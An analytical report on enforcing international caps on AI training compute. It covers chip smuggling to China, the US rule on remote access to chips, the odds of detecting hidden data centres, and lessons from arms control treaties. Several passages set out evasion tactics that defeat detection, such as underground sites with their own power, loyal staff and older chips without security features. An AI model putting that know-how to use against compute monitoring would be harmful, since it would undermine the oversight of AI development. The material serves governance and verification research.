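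In a much larger case, the US Justice Department accuses Super Micro employees of selling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China, according to Epoch AI. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Prosecutors say the intermediary couldn't have stored or used most of what it ordered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the charges became public.

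Investigators have had less success with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US controls. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation but had announced no charges by mid-November 2026.

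On November 23, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so they now need licences that it will probably refuse. The listing followed criticism from lawmakers and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, according to the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't claim that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One former official doubts that the listing will have much effect on chips made in Taiwan, but a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

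Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If the missing Megaspeed chips have an innocent explanation, the list's total would fall by more than a third. But an undiscovered scheme of similar size would add over 100,000 H100-equivalents to the true total.

### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that after October 2023 they couldn't lawfully buy the best chips for a foreign data centre, but apparently could rent time on somebody else's. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and new data centres there served Chinese customers. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* quotes a US senator's letter citing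 reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models this way.

BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, so these rentals looked like lawful displacement. But its interim rule on remote access, filed on November 16, 2026, and in force three days later, treats the 2023 restriction as having always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that read the restriction more narrowly to report themselves. An analyst measuring compliance might have counted none of these rentals as violations in October 2026 but might have to count many of them in December.

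The licence threshold of about 750 H100s counts the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies. It also applies across linked sites, so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid it. A supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about restricted use. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

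The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same article reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

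A court might still limit the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress hasn't settled the matter, and the rule is open for public comment until January 19.

Even a fully enforced rule would allow a lot of training. At half their rated speed, 750 H100s complete 10^25 FLOP in about ten months and 10^24 in a month. The threshold may suit a policy of slowing China's leading labs, but a cap at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would need a much lower threshold.

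Closing the rental route could also increase smuggling. According to the Institute for Progress, remote rental supplied slightly more of China's AI compute than smuggling did. If a third of that demand moved to smugglers and they could meet it, smuggling would grow by about 40%. A rise in chip resale prices in China during 2027 would suggest that former renters were looking for chips to buy.

The US restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025, and the Financial Times found that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China by July. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction that month. This suggests that increasing legal supply reduces smuggling, but it isn't conclusive because China then limited H20 imports itself and nobody knows whether smuggling recovered.

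### The agency that enforces the rules

BIS is small compared with the trade it polices. In fiscal year 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and roughly 500 to 600 staff, who enforced export controls on many goods besides chips. The alleged Super Micro sales alone were worth about 13 times that budget.

Enforcement has achieved some results. In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations into smuggled chips, and Commerce claimed an eighteenfold increase in penalties across all its export control cases. But the US added no new companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision, more than a year later. The rules have changed repeatedly too. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse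 licences for certain chips going to China with case-by-case review. Smugglers' expectations about punishment depend on all of this, so an analyst can't infer the strength of enforcement from the maximum sentence.

A small agency can achieve more by making companies do more of the checking. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors and allowing only approved shipping companies to carry the chips. The Taiwanese case suggests a limit to this approach, since the alleged smugglers had help from employees of the companies that were supposed to check them.

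### What would be different under a cap

A cap that limits only the size of training runs would not by itself create a black market in chips, because a developer could legally buy any number of them to run existing models, then use them for a forbidden training run. Illegal supply becomes important when the cap also restricts hardware, as the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would.

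A shared cap could control supply better than export controls do, because if the US, China, Taiwan and the other main producing countries all joined, they could track every new chip from the factory. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is only about 3% of the world's stock, so under export controls smugglers have needed to divert only a small part of an enormous legal trade. Under a cap, they would still have older, unregistered chips, possibly more than a million of them, but these would gradually wear out.

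Participating states could also make the trade illegal in both the exporting and the importing country. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China today, so vendors are free to advertise. If China prosecuted them, vendors would face more risk and charge more. Analysts would lose much of their evidence, because reporters could no longer count vendors and ask them about their stock.

But under a shared cap, demand for smuggled chips would also come from within member countries, including from American companies far richer than most buyers of smuggled chips. The developer in the earlier example, with $2 billion to gain, could pay $300,000 for each of the 6,300 H100s that a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs and still make a small profit. A smuggler who bought the chips at $30,000 each could lose almost nine out of ten to customs before the trade became unprofitable. Seizures would hardly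 deter this trade, so enforcers would have to rely on prison sentences and on limiting the number of unregistered chips.

Even an illegal supply far smaller than China's could defeat a low cap. At 1% of Epoch AI's low estimate, smugglers would deliver 2,900 H100-equivalents. Running at half speed, these chips could complete four runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year, but a single run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 22 years.

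## Estimating the chance that a violation is detected

An evader with enough chips still has to finish its training run before anyone finds out. An estimate of detection probability needs to specify the type of violation and the period it covers. "A 40% chance of detection" could mean that inspectors find 40% of hidden sites each year, that they eventually find 40% of them, or that they notice 40% of false declarations at sites they already visit.

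Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcers' work into three problems:

- **Preventing escape** means keeping the chips at monitored sites from taking part in a forbidden run.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition** means getting every new chip into a monitored site.
- **Detecting hidden capacity** means finding the chips that already exist somewhere else.

They think governments could control monitored chips and new chips even under a low cap. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. They expect enforcement to fail first on hidden capacity, because a smaller site is harder to distinguish from an ordinary building. If every new chip reached a monitored site, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the cap took effect.

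Most proposals focus on monitored chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two of the four proposals that set a compute limit (Al Ramiah and colleagues' and Aguirre's) contain no method for finding hidden sites.

### The methods and what they need

| Method | Needs from the inspected state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Sales and production records, access to factories | Misses chips that disappeared before counting began |
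| Satellite images | Nothing | Small, underground or disguised sites |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly | See only the outside of a building |
| Electricity records | Help from power companies | A site can generate its own power |
| Inspections | Entry to the site | Inspectors need to know where to go |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Legal protection and access to staff | Few or loyal staff |
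| Intelligence | Nothing | Hard to prove to other governments |
| Devices at declared sites | Permission to install them | Most are not ready |

A state that wants to cheat can refuse to provide most of this help. Refusal is a warning sign, and the treaty can make it a violation, but it doesn't reveal where the chips are.

Chip accounting has the same limit. Epoch AI has traced 78% of frontier chips to their owners but only 15% to specific buildings. It searched only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that may stay unaccounted for as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

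Scher and Thiergart still prefer counting chips to searching for secret data centres. They think inspectors could immediately start counting the chips at declared sites and installing security cameras, if governments let them in.

### Finding a site from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody has tried to hide them. The sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on small buildings. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

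The test behind the 10 MW figure was small. Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real detection limit could be anywhere in that gap. Even a classifier that found 30 out of 30 larger sites could still be missing up to one in ten. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

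Finding sites across a whole country is harder still. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Most of these sites' owners aren't trying to hide them.

A site at the 10 MW limit will also be able to run more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Google site runs 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and will run 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. At those ratios, 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in 2028. Computing power per megawatt would grow more slowly for an evader using old or smuggled chips.

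Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, and a site drawing only 100 kW resembles millions of commercial customers. Training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is an average of 150 kW for a run a little over half the lowest proposed cap. The same paper found no published estimate of how often power records would wrongly suggest AI training.

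A hidden data centre may be much easier to find during construction than once it is running. Teague and colleagues conclude that heat from a working underwater data centre would probably go unnoticed outside shallow, calm water. But building one requires a pressure vessel, which few shipyards can make, and a power cable, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Satellites and ship-tracking signals could pick up both the shipyard work and the cable laying. A hidden site on land offers fewer such clues, but builders still have to bring in power and cooling equipment.

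### Relying on people

Staff might report a site that no sensor would find. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 87%. With 20 employees it would be 18%. The 1% is a guess, and the rate would be lower for staff chosen for their loyalty or afraid for their families. A whistleblower also needs someone to tell, and finding that person is easier at a company in California than in a military laboratory.

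Intelligence agencies can look for violations without permission, but an agency that learns of a site from a spy may be unable to show other governments its evidence without exposing the source. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but flood analysts with noise and disinformation, and that human sources should therefore be valued more. If this is right, better satellites and software might raise the probability of detection less than their makers expect.

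### What a missed site could train

Suppose a hidden site runs at 40% of its chips' rated speed. With 10,000 H100s, it performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to pass three proposed caps.

| H100-equivalents | Detectable if unconcealed? | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No, from outside | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 790 years |
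| 1,000 | With difficulty | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A site just too small for satellites to find reliably can exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in about a month but needs about eight years to exceed a cap of 10^27. Enforcers of a 10^27 cap can therefore concentrate on sites several times larger, which are hard to hide. If the cap is 10^24 or 10^25, they have to find sites with 1,000 chips, which satellites are little help in finding.

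This favours high caps, but a high cap also permits more dangerous models.

A determined state might also hide far more than 10,000 chips. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, which concerns a proposed international deal on AI, gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, without accounting for detection. At 40% of rated speed, that project would pass 10^27 FLOP in under three weeks. At present efficiency, it would also have to hide a power supply of about 1.5 GW, which is 150 times the size that satellites can usually find. Spreading the chips over many sites would make each site harder to notice, but would require more builders and operators, any of whom could reveal the project.

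### Checking sites that a state has declared

An evader that can misuse a declared site may not need a hidden one. Inspectors can look for this by adding up all the work a site's chips have done and checking that too little chip time remains for a forbidden run. How thorough they have to be depends on the cap. For example, a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of rated speed performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

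| Cap | Share of the year's chip time that inspectors must account for |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 99.9% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 99.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 92% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 21% |

If a developer could pool the unexplained time at several sites, inspectors would have to account for more at each.

Software can already classify what chips are doing from their power use, network traffic and similar signals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when operators weren't trying to fool them. If a classifier failed to flag training on 5% of this site's chip time, the developer could use that time for six training runs a year of 10^25 FLOP each.

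Inspectors could instead rerun pieces of the declared work and compare the results. Sampling reduces the computation this takes. If 1% of the declared pieces are false and inspectors rerun 300 chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece. But they need a data centre that both sides trust, and the developer has to save its progress often enough for inspectors to restart the work partway through. Training also doesn't always give the same result twice, so the results may differ even when the declaration is true.

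Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten. Their RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which had not been formally peer reviewed, describes six layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They believe a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and they treat satellite images only as a supplement.

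Part of the disagreement comes from scale. Baker and colleagues study rules on running thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months at 40% of rated speed perform about 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues' optimism therefore applies to caps around that level or higher, but not to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which the same chips would pass in ten days.

Scher and Thiergart also think verification is feasible, even if governments need it very soon, but they rely more on inspectors' access to data centres, which can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet. In a third large study, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also outlines workable approaches and expects the greatest political difficulty with AI in mobile devices such as weapons. All three studies therefore give some support to a cap on large data centres, provided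 that states let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten are pessimistic about what states would hide from those inspectors.

### Which hardware checks exist

Many proposals depend on chips that report their own location or activity. The table is based mainly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use.

| Check | What exists | What is missing |
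|---|---|---|
| Usage records from cloud providers | Providers keep them for billing | Private data centres, shared records between providers |
| Location checks that time a chip's replies to distant servers | Software methods close to use | Strong protection for the secret key that identifies the chip |
| Confidential computing, which shields code and data while a chip processes them | Works on a single H100 | Support for large clusters, protection against states |
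| Operation counters inside chips | H100s have counters meant for debugging | Counters that the owner can't alter |
| Proof that a training run happened as declared | Research protocols | A version that is both efficient and provably secure |
| Off-switches that need a regularly renewed licence | Circuit designs | Prototypes, then new chips that contain them |

Location checks look like the best value. By one estimate, running them from a few dozen servers around the world would cost less than $1 million over several years. They would confirm where a cooperating owner's chips are, and inspectors would have a reason to visit if a chip stopped replying. They wouldn't locate older chips that never had the software needed to reply.

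On-chip counters would take much longer. The same paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips contained them. By that estimate, if work began now, enough chips would have counters some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. One alternative uses a secure processor to monitor what an AI chip does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports no consensus among experts on how long it would take to develop hardware that rival states could rely on, or how much it would cost. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

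The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sketches a complete system for checking declared sites, but the design still needs criticism on paper before anyone tries to defeat it in a laboratory. A cap that took effect in 2027 would therefore depend on inspectors, cameras, company records and informants. An analyst shouldn't assume it would have the detection rates that people hope for from later hardware.

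Progress in training methods could also make some of these devices less effective. Scher and Thiergart consider low-bandwidth connections, which permit inference but not large training runs, especially promising. They suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links outside it. Developers have since learned to train with far less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions one distributed run, INTELLECT-1, that synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes, and start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those models are well behind the frontier, and nobody seems to have established how slow the links would have to be to prevent large training runs.

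### Detection over several years

If the chance of detecting a site is p each year, then:

chance of detection within t years = 1 − (1 − p)^t

A 20% yearly chance of detection becomes 49% over three years, and a 40% chance becomes 78%. Enforcers with a low chance of detecting a violation in any one year can therefore still find most long-running violations.

To stop a model, though, they have to find the site before the run ends. The table gives the chance of detecting a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents by the time its run passes each cap.

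| Yearly chance of detection | By 10^25 FLOP (29 days) | By 10^26 FLOP (9.5 months) | By 10^27 FLOP (7.9 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 57% |
| 20% | 2% | 16% | 83% |
| 40% | 4% | 33% | 98% |

Enforcers are more likely to find a site before it passes the compute cap if it takes time to build. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each year and construction takes a year before the run starts, they have a 21% chance of finding it before the run passes 10^25 FLOP, compared with 2% without the construction year.

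The formula also assumes that an undetected site has the same chance of being found every year. But some sites may be so well hidden that nobody will ever find them. Suppose half of all hidden sites have a 40% yearly chance of detection and the other half have none. The average chance in the first year is 20%, and from that the formula predicts that enforcers will find 49% of the sites within three years and 89% within ten. They would actually find 39% and 50%. An analyst who isn't sure about p should calculate the result for each plausible value and average the results, because putting an average p into the formula overestimates the chance of detection over several years.

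### Methods that fail together

The same multiplication can combine the chances of several methods in one year. If four methods each have an independent 30% chance of finding a site that year, the chance that at least one finds it is 76%. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares such combinations to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

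But a single evasion tactic often defeats several detection methods. An underground site with its own generator evades both satellites and electricity records. A small, loyal team defeats whistleblower programmes, interviews and probably some spies. A hidden site full of older chips has no built-in security features and none of the attached devices, so it escapes three of Baker and colleagues' six "largely independent" layers.

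Suppose half of evaders are careless and half are careful. Each of the four methods has a 55% chance of detecting a careless evader and a 5% chance of detecting a careful one, for an average of 30%. Together the methods catch 96% of the careless evaders and 19% of the careful ones, or 57% overall. Treating the methods as independent, each with a 30% chance, would give 76%, which is 19 percentage points too high. A state that has prepared for years is likely to be careful, so the analyst should use a detection rate closer to 19% for that state.

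A new detection method is most useful against sites that the other methods would miss. Another satellite would do little to help find an underground site, but a reward for informants might help a lot. Forecasters should describe a few ways of hiding a site and, for each one, estimate every method's chance of finding it.

### False alarms

Enforcers can detect more violations by flagging sites on weaker evidence, but they will then flag more innocent sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. Suppose 20 of 30,000 sites are breaking the cap, and a screening test flags 90% of violators and 1% of innocent sites. The test would flag 18 violators and about 300 innocent sites, so only about 6% of the flagged sites would be violators.

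A second test of the same quality, applied to the 318 flagged sites, would leave 16 violators and cut the number of innocent sites from 300 to three, but it would raise the number of missed violators from two to four. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If cryptocurrency mines look like violators in both satellite images and electricity records, most of the 300 false alarms will remain.

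A high cap reduces this problem because inspectors can ignore small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of at most 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, though it probably omits some in China. If five of these sites were violators, the same test would flag four or five of them along with 13 compliant sites, and inspectors could visit every flagged site.

Under a low cap, governments would have to admit inspectors to hundreds of innocent buildings, including military ones. They might respond by limiting the number of inspections or by demanding stronger evidence before each one. If a stricter standard of evidence cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and sensitivity to 60%, the original 30,000 sites would yield 12 true alarms and 30 false ones. Inspectors would have much less work, but eight violators would go undetected.

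False alarms also weaken deterrence. In the discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one commenter objects that a single flag is enough to deter cheating only if it reliably indicates cheating. If most flags are false alarms, a government that cheated can plausibly claim that its own flag is one too. An analyst should therefore estimate the chance that a violation leads to evidence other governments would accept, which may be well below the chance that somebody notices the violation.

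### Choosing a number

No inspector has yet had to look for an illegal training site, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a detection rate. The closest figure may be Epoch AI's very uncertain estimate that about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected.

For a company hiding 1,000 H100-equivalents in a country with a free press and independent courts, a yearly detection chance of 10% to 50% seems defensible, mostly through purchase records and staff. If the company needs six months to set up the site and another nine and a half to pass 10^25 FLOP, enforcers have a 13% to 59% chance of finding it before it passes that threshold. A state hiding 10,000 H100-equivalents has a more conspicuous site but more control over its staff and utilities. With a yearly detection chance of 10% to 40% and a year of construction, the chance of finding the site before it passes 10^25 FLOP is 11%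 to 42%. These ranges are judgments, and an analyst who offers narrower ones should explain the evidence for them.

Governments have to decide what chance of missing a violation is acceptable, and that decision is political rather than technical. War on the Rocks points out that when governments argued over the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban, each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. Governments that feared a single forbidden run could cause a catastrophe would presumably want a far lower chance of missing one than the figures above imply.

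## Hidden weapons programmes under arms control treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian reactors and fuel plants to check that states don't take material from them for bombs. For decades, its inspectors have had numerical targets for how much missing material they should notice, how soon and with what probability. An agency enforcing compute caps could set similar targets. But the IAEA's targets cover only material that a state has declared, and states that wanted forbidden weapons mostly worked at secret sites.

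### The inspectors' standard

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn missing material into metal parts for a weapon. Its estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

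The deadlines for detection roughly follow these times. In the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the deadlines are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that hasn't been in a reactor, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their sampling to have a 90% chance of detecting a missing significant quantity when they want high assurance and a 20% chance when low assurance is enough. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

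The standard is looser than it sounds, because a state that diverted plutonium metal could finish making bomb parts before the one-month deadline for detection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also reports that critics think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of a significant quantity.

Under a compute cap, the significant quantity would be the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run, and the deadline for detection would be the length of that run. Based on the earlier run times, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would require a check at least every nine months at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents and every four weeks at one with 10,000. A site with 100,000 would need permanent instruments, like the unattended cameras and measuring machines the IAEA already uses at nuclear plants.

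### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the US and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. War on the Rocks stresses that neither number came from a seismologist. More inspections would have given Washington more assurance but also more opportunities to spy.

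Suppose instruments record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 6% chance of picking the right one with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. If other intelligence narrows the list to ten, the chances rise to 30% and 70%, so the four extra visits add 40 percentage points instead of 8.

The two sides never agreed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed inspectors, and both countries kept testing underground. Setting a compute cap so high that only large, visible sites could break it would be a similar choice.

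Later technology removed much of the doubt the negotiators had argued over. A network planned to have 300 sensor stations now monitors for nuclear explosions, and Baker notes that it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Governments also became more willing to admit inspectors. The main US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties from 1987 onwards allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year, but only at declared sites.

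### Seven violations

The table lists seven well-known violations of arms control agreements. Start dates are approximate. The Soviet programme began before the treaty took effect, so the table uses the year the treaty took effect as its start date.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Delay | What exposed it | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | 1981 | 1991 | 10 years | Defeat in the Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the programme | No bomb |
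| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 years | Inspectors' measurements | Talks, then a freeze in 1994 | Left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran, enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years | An exiled opposition group | Sanctions, then a deal in 2015 | No known bomb by 2025, when Israel and the US attacked |
| Iran, Fordow plant | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence | Inspections and more sanctions | The US bombed the plant in 2025 |
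| Soviet Union, biological | 1975 | 1989 | 14 years | A defector | Private pressure, then visits | Moscow admitted the programme in 1992 |
| Syria, chemical | 2013 | 2017 | 3.5 years | A sarin attack | US missile strikes, loss of voting rights in 2021 | Assad's government never gave a full account |
| Italy, heavy cruiser | 1931 | 1936 | 5 years | Repairs in a British dock | No serious penalty | The limits lapsed at the end of 1936 |

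**Iraq** ran part of its secret programme in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting. Intelligence agencies detected little more than the inspectors did. On the second day of the 1991 war, US officials claimed that air strikes had crippled Iraq's small nuclear programme, but RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) recounts that later analysis found it much larger and less damaged. The treaty probably slowed Iraq down, because inspectors were watching its declared reactor fuel and it had to build secret plants to make its own material. Export controls and Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor also helped keep Iraq from building a bomb.

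The failure led governments to strengthen the rules. From 1997, states could sign an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places at short notice and take samples there.

**North Korea** is the only case in the table that routine inspections exposed. It declared a small amount of plutonium, and inspectors found on their first inspections that it had processed more. The freeze that followed held back its plutonium production for about eight years, though North Korea also began working on uranium enrichment. Its nuclear programme was discovered the quickest but had the worst outcome, because nobody was able or willing to make North Korea stop for good.

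**Iran** hid its enrichment work for 17 years. It built its second enrichment plant, at Fordow, to hold about 3,000 uranium-enriching centrifuges. According to Iran Watch, that many centrifuges need only about 32,000 square feet, or twice the ice surface of a hockey rink. IAEA inspectors later took samples at three other suspected sites and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Foreign governments had told the inspectors about at least some of these sites. Iran still had no known bomb 40 years after its centrifuge work began. Inspections, sanctions, sabotage and Iran's own hesitation may all have contributed, and nobody can separate their effects with much confidence.

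The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then expanded its weapons programme behind an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Moscow blamed on bad meat. The US made its suspicions public in 1980 but couldn't prove them, and the full scale of the programme emerged only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. There is little sign that the treaty slowed the programme. It may have restrained other countries, but it didn't cause the US to renounce biological weapons, which the US had already done in 1969.

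**Syria** joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. Inspectors found gaps in the declaration within months, and in 2017 a sarin attack proved that Syria still had nerve agent. Destroying the declared stock was still a large gain, because the harm chemical weapons do is roughly proportional to how much of them an army has and uses. A compute cap that stopped most forbidden runs would be a similar success only if the harm from those runs was also roughly proportional to their number.

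The naval treaties between the world wars come closest to a compute cap, because they set numerical limits. From 1922, the main naval powers limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and cruisers to 10,000 tons, and capped each navy's total battleship tonnage. No inspectors checked the weights. In 1936 an Italian cruiser, the *Gorizia*, was repaired in a British dock at Gibraltar, where dockyard staff discovered that it weighed well over 11,000 tons. Several Japanese cruisers were also heavier than Japan had declared.

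The cheating was small compared with what the limits achieved. The limits stopped a battleship race for more than a decade, while the known violators exceeded the weight limit by perhaps 10% to 20%. A developer that exceeded a compute cap by 20% would gain very little, since each noticeable step in capability has usually taken several times more compute. The navies' lawful responses mattered more than the cheating, because navies put money into cruisers, which the 1922 treaty did not limit in number. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and after the limits lapsed it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

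Numerical limits did better once states could check them. Baker examined the three missile treaties with extensive inspections and found only one accusation of a serious secret violation. In 2014, the US accused Russia of developing an intermediate-range missile, 26 years after a treaty banning such missiles took effect, and the US later withdrew from the treaty. Baker also found no widely accepted case of either side trying to keep far more long-range weapons than its limit allowed.

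### How often states cheat

A list of famous cases can't show how often states violate treaties, because it leaves out the states that complied. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) provides a better starting point. Fuhrmann and Tkach searched public records for every plant built between 1939 and 2012 to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from spent fuel, the hardest steps in making a bomb. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and 21 of those countries built at least one plant in secret. A later version of the dataset, *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016), covers 253 plants.

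This is good evidence that governments often choose secrecy when they build something this sensitive. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of capable states break treaties, because some built their secret plants before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it.

Baker cites a count of seven states that violated the NPT itself by pursuing nuclear weapons as non-nuclear-weapon members: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The violation rate depends heavily on which states the analyst compares them with.

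| Comparison group | Approximate size | Share that pursued weapons |
|---|---|---|
| All members without nuclear weapons | 185 | 4% |
| Those that have operated a research reactor | 61 | 11% |
| Those that have built an enrichment or separation plant | 23 | 26–30% |

The last two group sizes are Fuhrmann and Tkach's totals minus the five recognised nuclear powers and the three states that never joined. The bottom row gives a range because one of the seven may have had no such plant.

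The bottom row is the most relevant to a compute cap, since most countries couldn't break a high cap even if they wanted to. Seven programmes among 23 capable states over 50 years is a rate of about 0.6% per state per year. If ten states could break a compute cap and each independently had that annual chance of starting a secret programme, there would be a 26% chance that at least one did so within five years.

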